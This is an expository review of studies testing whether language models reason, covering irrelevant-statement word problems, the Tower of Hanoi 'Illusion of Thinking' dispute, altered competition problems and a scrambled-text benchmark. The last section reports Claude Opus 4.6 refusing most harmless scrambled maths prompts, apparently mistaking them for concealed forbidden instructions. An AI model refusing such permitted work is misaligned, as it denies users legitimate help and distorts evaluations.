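| Rolls go into boxes and boxes into crates. How many boxes does a man need? | Giving the number of crates | 92% | 72% |

The tempting mistake accounted for 91% of all the errors. The problem about Billy's pencils is the closest match to the one about Oliver's kiwis, and between 10% and 27% of people subtracted the irrelevant number in it. The online participants were paid 18 cents, so they may not have tried very hard, and the problems did not come from GSM-NoOp. The results therefore can't serve as a pass mark for models, but they do show that people who can reason can still systematically use irrelevant numbers.

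People make some of these mistakes through carelessness, not only because they assume that the numbers must matter. Lawson and colleagues came close to testing this by letting 602 other participants pick the prices in the chips problem themselves, which gave them less reason to read an intention into the prices. More than half still added up all three. Carelessness could also explain some of the models' errors.

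People and models do not always fail on the same problems. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* describes an experiment with puzzles whose answers depend on the number of people, such as how much a group of workers produces.

The altered puzzles in that 2024 study describe a group walking together instead of working together, so the number of people no longer matters. This change made the puzzles easier for humans. The language models often still used the number of people, which accounted for 52.8% of their errors on the altered puzzles. This is better evidence for pattern matching than the kiwi problem, because the human results show that the new wording was clear enough.

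### A rebuilt set with controls

Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so later researchers have had to write their own versions. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math*, had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest three statements for each template and picked one by hand. It had to leave the answer unchanged and still be plausible enough to distract. They also wrote two kinds of harmless filler, one that reused the number from the distracting statement in a neutral description and one with no digits at all. The scores, in per cent, are for models that wrote out their steps:

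| Model | No addition | Filler without digits | Filler with a number | Distracting statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0 | 94.1 | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.9 | 85.6 | 78.3 | 55.6 |

Extra text by itself barely lowers accuracy, and an irrelevant number lowers it a little. Most of the drop comes from the meaning of the added statement, so these models are not simply using every number in the problem in their calculations.

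Gemma-2-9B lost 30 points here and 57 on Apple's set. The prompts also differed, but the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on who writes the irrelevant statements.

Qu and Gomes also looked for the source of the error inside Llama, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They took a problem that the model solved with filler but failed with the distracting statement. They then copied the model's internal state from the filler run into the failing run. Copying the state at layers up to 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments suggest that the model selects its arithmetic operations between those layers, before it fills in the numbers. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (small units that pick out relevant earlier text) in those layers fixed 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number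 of heads elsewhere.

They conclude that the distraction corrupts one stage of an otherwise orderly process rather than causing "a global breakdown of reasoning". This is a problem for the strong form of the pattern-matching claim. But it doesn't show whether the added sentence misled the model or the model reasonably took it as relevant, since either would lead the model to plan a subtraction.

### The 2026 retest

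In March 2026, independent researchers ran a retest to address this ambiguity. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template. Opus 4.6 then wrote an irrelevant statement for each problem, following the three examples in Apple's paper, and 945 of the altered problems were usable. With these statements added, scores fell by almost as much as in 2024.

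The researchers next had GPT-5.5 judge whether each added statement was truly irrelevant. It passed only 117 of the 945 (12%). In one that passed, Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, but the question asked about a later total. In one that failed, three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out on review to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the score. On the 117 remaining problems, the models scored 0 to 2 points lower than on the same problems without the added statement, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

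The researchers caution that their statements may be easier than Apple's or differ in other ways, that they used a fifth as many problems, and that success at grade-school mathematics doesn't show that models can reason in general. With 117 problems, they could also miss a real drop of a few points, but not one of 30 points.

A more serious worry is that a language model did the filtering. If models tend to mistake irrelevant statements for relevant ones, GPT-5.5 may have removed the problems that models get wrong. For example, it rejected a remark that bags had held a different weight *last season*, which most people would probably ignore. Claude Opus, as a second judge, passed 36% of the statements, and the two judges agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drop disappeared whichever judge did the filtering, which is some reassurance, but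 both are language models and may share the same bias. None of these studies had people judge the same statements, which would settle much of this question.

### Overcome, misdescribed or trained away

According to the retest, Apple's findings no longer describe frontier models. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also had no significant drop on the filtered problems, so its drop disappeared because the problems changed, not because models have improved since then. For GPT-4o at least, the drop reported in the 2024 paper probably reflected a tendency to use doubtful information rather than an inability to reason.

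o1-preview also showed some real progress, losing half as many points on GSM-NoOp as GPT-4o did. According to The Decoder, *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) similarly found that irrelevant context hurt 13 models more than any other change to the prompts but barely affected o1-preview.

Other recent tests still find failures, but the evidence is more limited. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested models on 60 hand-written Bangla problems containing irrelevant information and concluded that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 was strongly robust. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues show an olympiad problem on which irrelevant information cut Qwen3.5's success rate from 60% to 20%. They chose this problem as an example of a large drop, and merely renaming things in it lowered the success rate just as much.

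The remaining possibility is training on similar problems, which does help to some extent. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training with strong distractors made models more robust, even on problems unlike those in the training set. Anantheswaran (2025), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, reports that distractors caused an average loss of about 26% and that such training produced a gain of about 8%. Outsiders can't check whether the developers of frontier models have trained them this way. But a model that had simply learned to discard added facts should have ignored the unfiltered statements too, and those still misled models in March 2026.

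The evidence for a real weakness is stronger for the small models of 2024. Phi-3-mini lost four times as many points as o1-preview on the same problems, and examples that showed Phi-3 what to ignore did not help it. These results show that small models were easily misled about which facts to use, which is a narrower claim than that language models cannot reason.

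## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles: the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Grade-school problems are too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. In June 2025, an Apple team that included several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that the models solve small versions but fail completely once the puzzles pass a certain size. The paper got wide press coverage, and critics soon pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution.

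The team had reasons to distrust competition mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did about as well without long chains of thought as with them, provided the ordinary versions could spend the same number of tokens on extra attempts. Long chains helped more on AIME 2024, and more again on AIME 2025. The newer problems may have been harder, but human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, while the models scored lower. Contamination of the older problems could also explain the pattern, but the team couldn't vary the difficulty of these benchmarks to find out.

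### Four puzzles

- In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping starts with *n* red checkers, an empty space and *n* blue checkers in a row. The two colours must swap sides. Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
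- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat. No actor may be in the company of another agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs, and three people for more.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern by moving only the top blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. The models had to list every move. A program then played the moves in order and accepted the solution only if all of them were legal and the puzzle ended in the right position. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

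### Where the models failed

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

| Puzzle | Size at which reasoning models collapsed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
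| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

The puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed depended on the model. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was almost perfect on 5 disks and close to zero on 8 or more. R1 solved 18.2% of attempts at 8 disks and none at 9. In Blocks World, R1 solved 44.1% of attempts with 4 blocks and collapsed at 30. The other reasoning models followed the same general pattern.

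The models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got bigger, then became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most models had plenty of tokens left. The decline was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude.

When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers had expected following a procedure to be much easier than devising one, so they concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

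This conclusion is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the pseudocode in the prompt tries each possible move in turn and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it would still have to find the solution by trial and error, whereas the Tower of Hanoi pseudocode specifies every move.

Some of the most telling evidence is in the chains of thought. In one published example, Claude tries to get two actors and two agents across the river, which takes only five crossings. It considers sending one pair over and bringing the agent back, and wrongly decides that this breaks the rules. Its final plan still starts with those two crossings. The third crossing then does break the rules, because it leaves an actor with the other agent while the actor's own agent is on the far bank, but Claude declares the plan correct.

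### Output limits

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that the collapse mostly came from the design of the experiment. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and spotted the mistake in River Crossing.

One objection is that long solutions exceed the 64,000-token limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The prompt also told models to include complete lists of moves while thinking. A model that wrote the list once in its thoughts and once in its answer would exceed the limit at 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the later version of their paper.

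But the models had already failed at 8 or 9 disks, where the list of moves takes at most about 5,000 tokens. The Apple team make this point in their reply and add that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks.

An earlier version of Lawsen's comment seemed to account for this. It assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, so the tokens needed grow with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, 6 disks need about 20,000 tokens and 7 need 81,000, which puts the limit almost exactly where the models began to fail. Readers objected that models don't work this way. Lawsen withdrew the assumption, corrected a mix-up between 5 and 10 tokens per move, and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the real limit.

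However, Lawsen kept the conclusion and now argued that models choose to stop early. One model in an informal replication had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may well explain some failures where the list of moves is unfinished, but it doesn't explain a wrong move at move 40.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so that no answer had to be long. In ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at 4 disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

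So the output limit was probably not the main cause, at least for this model. The test tells us less about mistakes that build up gradually, because one wrong move in any batch still makes the whole attempt fail.

According to Lawsen, several readers had noticed that on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, models skip most of the working and go straight to the list of moves. This may help explain why their chains of thought shrink. But Gemini's tokens per request also fell on the largest puzzles when it had only a few moves to write, so the prospect of a long list can't be the whole explanation.

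### Puzzles with no solution

The objection about River Crossing is correct. Apple's team tested six or more pairs with a boat for three and scored every attempt as a failure, but those puzzles can't be solved without breaking the rules. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, a boat for three can get at most five, and a boat for four or more can get any number across.

Lawsen wrote that models were losing marks for correctly recognising an impossible puzzle, but gave no example of a model recognising one. The zero scores on that puzzle are worthless as evidence, whatever the models wrote. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from the later version, explaining that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs. That understates the problem, because the puzzle can't be solved at that size.

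They also replied that the models they tested had mostly failed starting at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that needs only 11 moves. Removing the impossible puzzles does not change that result, but it may not apply to other models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the models Apple tested had failed. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

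Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. These puzzles have a simple repeating solution in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, and 100 pairs get across in 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to search for a less obvious plan. The 100-pair result is good evidence that the model can keep up a pattern for about 200 moves, but weak evidence that it can plan.

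The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, as the replication concludes, although its discussion wrongly says that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat that holds three have many solutions. By the replication's own rule, they have none. Shojaee's team suggest, but did not test, another reason why models did so much worse on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi: larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

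### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, since its 32,767 moves are far too many to list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for strong statistics.

The function is short. To move a stack of *n* disks, it moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top. It works for 3 disks or for 15. Writing it shows that a model knows the method. Under the process definition of reasoning, it is poor evidence of anything more, because models have very likely seen the function many times in training.

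Shojaee and colleagues reply similarly to the suggestion that models should be allowed to use tools. They compare it to a student's complaint in a mathematics exam that software could do the integrals. The examiner already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands the subject.

That is a fair defence of banning tools, but the analogy can also be used against those who make it. If a student explained the method correctly, carried it out for 100 steps and then made a mistake, an examiner would not normally conclude that the student didn't understand it. The Tower of Hanoi dispute is largely about whether carrying out a known method without error counts as reasoning.

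### How small errors add up

The exact-match formula of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also applies here, with moves in place of tokens. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of solving *n* disks is *p* raised to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99.9% per move | Solved at 99.3% per move |
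|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 80% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 41% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 17% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | Under 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Effectively zero |

A model that gets 99.3% of moves right would usually solve the puzzle with 5 disks and almost never with 10, even though it is equally reliable on every move. R1's results fit the 99.3% column quite well. It solved 18.2% of its attempts at 8 disks and none of its 25 attempts at 9. A model with a 3% chance of solving 9 disks would fail all 25 attempts about half the time.

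The formula also explains why the first mistakes came so early. If the error rate is constant, a model makes its first mistake after about the same number of moves on average, however long the full solution is. The early mistakes are a good answer to the objection about output limits, but they are also what we would expect if small errors were the cause. If the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, it is not surprising that giving them the algorithm didn't help.

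Shojaee and colleagues found it strange that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. In single attempts, this would be unremarkable, because a model with a 1% error rate per move has a 39% chance of failing before move 50 and a 37% chance of getting past move 100. But if those figures are typical of many attempts, the error rate must rise with the number of disks, and the simple formula is wrong.

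To test whether chance caused the collapse, the team ran R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. R1 still collapsed at 8 disks, which rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause. But the most likely token can also be wrong, and at temperature zero a model tends to repeat the same mistake. In Blocks World with 4 blocks, R1 scored 44.1% under ordinary sampling but collapsed at temperature zero. There is also only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size, so repeated runs at this setting add very little information.

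Occasional slips can't explain the failures on the short puzzles. A model that got 99.3% of moves right would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle 93% of the time and a 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle 84% of the time. To score under 5% on 11 moves, a model would have to get about one move in four wrong. More likely, the models could not find a legal plan or could not check one, as in Claude's attempt with two pairs. The formula also doesn't explain why the chains of thought get shorter.

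The Tower of Hanoi received most of the attention in the dispute, but the paper's results on Checker Jumping and River Crossing with three pairs are better evidence of a failure to reason.

### Following a plan for a long time

Later researchers separated planning from execution by giving models the plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues used a task that required almost no planning. The model received a dictionary that gave each word a number. At every turn the tester named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without intermediate steps, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell to fewer than half of its runs correct within 15 turns.

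The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes. When the team edited the record to include more wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and making the model bigger did not solve the problem. Wrong answers in the record did not affect reasoning models.

The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step if errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models Apple tested failed at execution, because they followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. Their argument is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi but much less so for River Crossing, where Claude's first mistake with three pairs came as early as move 4.

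Raju and Netrapalli ran a version of the Tower of Hanoi that required no planning. They asked two Gemini 2.5 models and R1 for the first moves of a 10-disk solution, and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list would be useless. The prompt included a rule for choosing the disk from the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased, and it followed the curve that their account of accumulating attention errors predicts. This is good evidence that execution errors are enough to produce such a collapse, though other causes may have contributed in Apple's tests.

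If execution is the problem, correcting each error as it occurs should remove the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each request gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong.

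If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and a lead of *k* votes wins, the chance of choosing correctly is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

If each answer is 99.9% accurate and a move needs a three-vote lead to be chosen, the system would choose a wrong move about once in a billion moves. It would then have a 99.9% chance of completing all million moves, compared with practically no chance without voting. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, which is not fully true in practice. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system finished without a mistake.

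Meyerson and colleagues also found that when the model saw only the current position, its error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. This is strong evidence that models can follow the logic of the Tower of Hanoi. It doesn't show whether they can plan, because people supplied the strategy and an ordinary program divided up the work.

### Retests in 2026

Voting did not work as well on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several newer reasoning models a correct strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Extra votes don't help on those few moves, because the wrong answer tends to win.

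With voting, GPT-5.2's results were very uneven. It solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16. Its typical mistake was clerical, adding or dropping a checker in a long row of the same colour when writing out the new position. The hard moves also differed between models, so they were not simply the hard parts of the puzzle. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 predict eight moves ahead and combined predictions from neighbouring positions, it solved the puzzle every time with 15 checkers of each colour and 80% of the time with 17, which takes 323 moves.

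This shows how a model can fail on one puzzle and solve a larger one, which had seemed odd in Apple's results. It probably doesn't explain the original collapse on Checker Jumping, because that came at only four checkers of each colour, where the rows are short, and Apple's models had to list only their moves.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World block-stacking tasks. Gemini 3.0 Pro still performed well when the researchers disguised the problem, and its thinking grew in proportion to the task instead of shrinking.

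Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, still found sharp drops in accuracy when they tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. They propose that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. But they also give the formula for how errors accumulate, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A solver that understood the puzzle perfectly but made one slip in every thousand moves would solve 8 disks most of the time and 12 disks almost never. An abrupt collapse therefore doesn't show whether the model was reasoning.

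## MATH-Perturb and the Robust Reasoning Benchmark: altered competition problems

Researchers have altered competition problems in two opposite ways to test whether models reason about them. Some change a few words so that a problem looks much the same but the usual method no longer solves it. Others leave the mathematics unchanged, scramble the text, and tell the model how to unscramble it.

A lower score means different things in the two tests. If a model fails after the mathematics has changed, it may have used the old method where it no longer works, or the new problem may be harder. If it fails on scrambled text, it may not have recovered the problem, in which case we learn little about its mathematical ability. Variants that change only names and numbers, like those in GSM-Symbolic, keep the text readable and the method valid, so they can't show whether a model would use a familiar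 method where it doesn't apply.

### Arithmetic in base 9

The idea of changing the rules of a familiar task goes back at least to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). The paper presents "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks, including addition, programming and chess. Each version keeps the task's general procedure but changes one of the usual conditions.

In the arithmetic task, models add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries as soon as it reaches nine, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. A model that has learned a general method of addition only needs to carry at a different point. To check that the models understood the instruction, the team also asked them for the next whole number after a given one. These are GPT-4's scores, in per cent:

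| Base | Next number | Addition, no worked examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the other bases might be inherently harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But difficulty doesn't explain the order of the scores well. Without worked examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This is good evidence that familiarity affected the score.

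It is not evidence that GPT-4 could only recite. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right, so it could mostly adapt once it had seen the procedure. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

In some of the other tasks, it is harder to rule out that the altered version was more difficult. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when list positions started at 1 instead of 0. In a music task, models had to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

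### Small changes that defeat the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to competition mathematics. Twelve PhD students took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH and wrote two variants of each: a simple one that the original method still solves, and a hard one with a small but fundamental change that makes the original method fail. They changed as little of the text as possible and gave both variants new answers, so a model that repeated a memorized answer would be wrong.

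A second annotator checked every answer, and the team looked again at each problem where OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the reference answer.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of those groups are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore be consecutive, with the second presenter in the middle. A consecutive group meets that condition one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for the three sitting together but not for the order, and answered 1/12.

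The team tested 18 models without worked examples. They banned tools because a brute-force search program would have solved many of the problems. Some of the results, in per cent and percentage points, are:

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant | Drop, original to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
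| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 15.4 |

The drops in the abstract are slightly different, 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, because they are relative to scores on the simple variants. Either way, the drops are far too large to be due to chance on 279 problems.

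The simple variants serve as a check for memorised answers, and MetaMath-13B is one clear case. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from its test set. On the simple variants of these problems, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the details changed, as one would expect if it had memorised them.

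The strongest models do not show this pattern. o1-mini did as well on the simple variants as on the originals, and its score on the hard variants fell by similar amounts whether the original came from the training set (14.6 points) or the test set (17.4 points). If memorization explains this drop, the model memorized methods rather than particular answers.

### Habit or difficulty

The hard variants are harder by design. The writers were instructed to create problems that need "deeper math understanding and harder problem-solving skills". They often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for brute force. Later papers also describe these variants as harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that they make the problems more complex to some extent, and *Beyond Normalization* (2026) reports that a small program trained to estimate a model's accuracy usually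 rated the simple variant easier than the hard one.

Huang and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that the hard variants are more difficult and that models are biased towards the kinds of reasoning they saw in training. The scores support the first conclusion but can't establish the second, because a perfectly flexible solver would also do worse on harder problems. Human scores on the variants would have helped to show how much harder they are, but the paper gives none.

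The models' errors provide better evidence. The team read 20 errors on hard variants where the model had solved at least one of the easier versions. They estimated that memorised methods or assumptions caused 40% of these errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they read 20 errors for each model, those percentages represent 8 and 5 errors, and the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

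o1-mini failed 56 hard variants after solving an easier version. Forty per cent of those is about 22 problems, or 8 percentage points. By this rough estimate, habit could account for half of o1-mini's drop, and ordinary mistakes on harder mathematics would account for the rest.

Some of the errors attributed to memory are not failures of mathematics at all. One original asks for all whole numbers *n* that satisfy

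⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the only solution is 5. The hard variant replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 under *n* with 3, and asks for the *smallest* solution. o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both work, then gave both instead of just 10. It had solved the new equation and answered the old question. In 20 attempts, it got the problem right 15 times and made this same mistake the other five.

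This example also shows that the two kinds of variant can be hard to tell apart. The original solution considers even and odd *n* separately. Nearly the same approach solves the new equation, with three cases for the remainder after dividing by 3. The old answer to the round-table problem, 1/12, is also useful, because dividing it by 3 gives the new answer.

Models rarely gave the original problem's answer to a hard variant. This accounted for 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors, 14 of GPT-4o's 169 and 13 of Claude's 171. Huang and colleagues expect memorised methods to become the main obstacle as models improve, and the shares fit that prediction, since o1-mini, the strongest of the three, has the highest. But its share could be higher simply because it made fewer mistakes of other kinds, and it also made the fewest mistakes of this kind.

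To separate habit from difficulty, researchers could write new problems that need the same harder methods but don't resemble any well-known problem. If models did better on those than on the hard variants, the familiar wording must have misled them. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote AIME 2024 problems to make them harder. DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking solved 28 of the 30 originals and 25 of the rewritten problems, while o3-mini solved 23 of each. A control is needed because small drops like DeepSeek's may reflect only the added difficulty.

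### Showing the model the original

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This should help with the simple variant, where the same steps apply, but it could mislead a model on the hard one.

| Model | Simple, no example | Simple, with original | Hard, no example | Hard, with original | Hard variants newly solved | Hard variants newly failed |
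|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 43.0 | 41 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 49.5 | 57 | 27 |

Claude gained 25 points on the simple variants, but most models gained less than 5 points on the hard ones because the example helped with some problems and hurt on others. Huang and colleagues interpret the new failures as cases where the solution to the original problem misled the model.

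The example probably caused some of o1-mini's 24 new failures, but answers also change from one run to the next. A model that solves a problem 75% of the time, as o1-mini did with the rounding equation, will go from right to wrong between two identical runs about 19% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed when the prompt stayed the same, so we can't tell how many of the 24 failures the example caused.

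Another comparison suggests that the old solution helps more than it hurts. When the prompt contained a random problem from the same branch of mathematics instead of the original, o1-mini scored 76.0% on the hard variants, GPT-4o 37.3% and Claude 40.9%. All three scored higher with the original, so parts of the old method seem to be useful even where the method as a whole fails.

### Thirteen ways to scramble a problem

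Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, wanted to avoid the problem of difficulty altogether. They applied 13 reversible rewritings to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, without changing the mathematics or the answers. The rewritings fall into four groups:

- Word substitutions insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swap terms for their opposites, or wrap them in meaningless labels, so that "prime" might become "2(prime)".
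- Interleaving mixes the problem with a second one, line by line, word by word or character by character.
- Reversals change the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters in each word. The last of these turns "least prime" into "tsael emirp".
- Grids lay the text out in a pattern, such as around the edge of a rectangle, or in a "snake" that runs along the first row and back along the second.

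The prompt includes a plain-English rule for undoing the rewriting, followed by an instruction to solve the problem. Only the "not not" version has no rule, because it needs none. The team used a program to confirm that each rewriting can be undone exactly. They describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but did not test this on people.

These are the average drops for five of the eight models, in percentage points:

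| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 |
| Nemotron-7B | 53 |

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude are closed models, and the other two are open-weight. Golikov and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have overfitted to how problems are usually presented. But a wrong answer to a scrambled problem can have several causes, and the average doesn't distinguish between them.

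### How refusals enter the score

Claude's drop is almost as large as that of Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model. The team looked at the answers and found that Claude had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, which is plausible but untested.

A refusal counts as a wrong answer. If a model solves 95% of ordinary problems, refuses 55% of the scrambled ones and solves 95% of the rest, its score on the scrambled problems is 0.45 × 95%, or about 43%. That is a drop of 52 points, although its mathematical ability hasn't changed.

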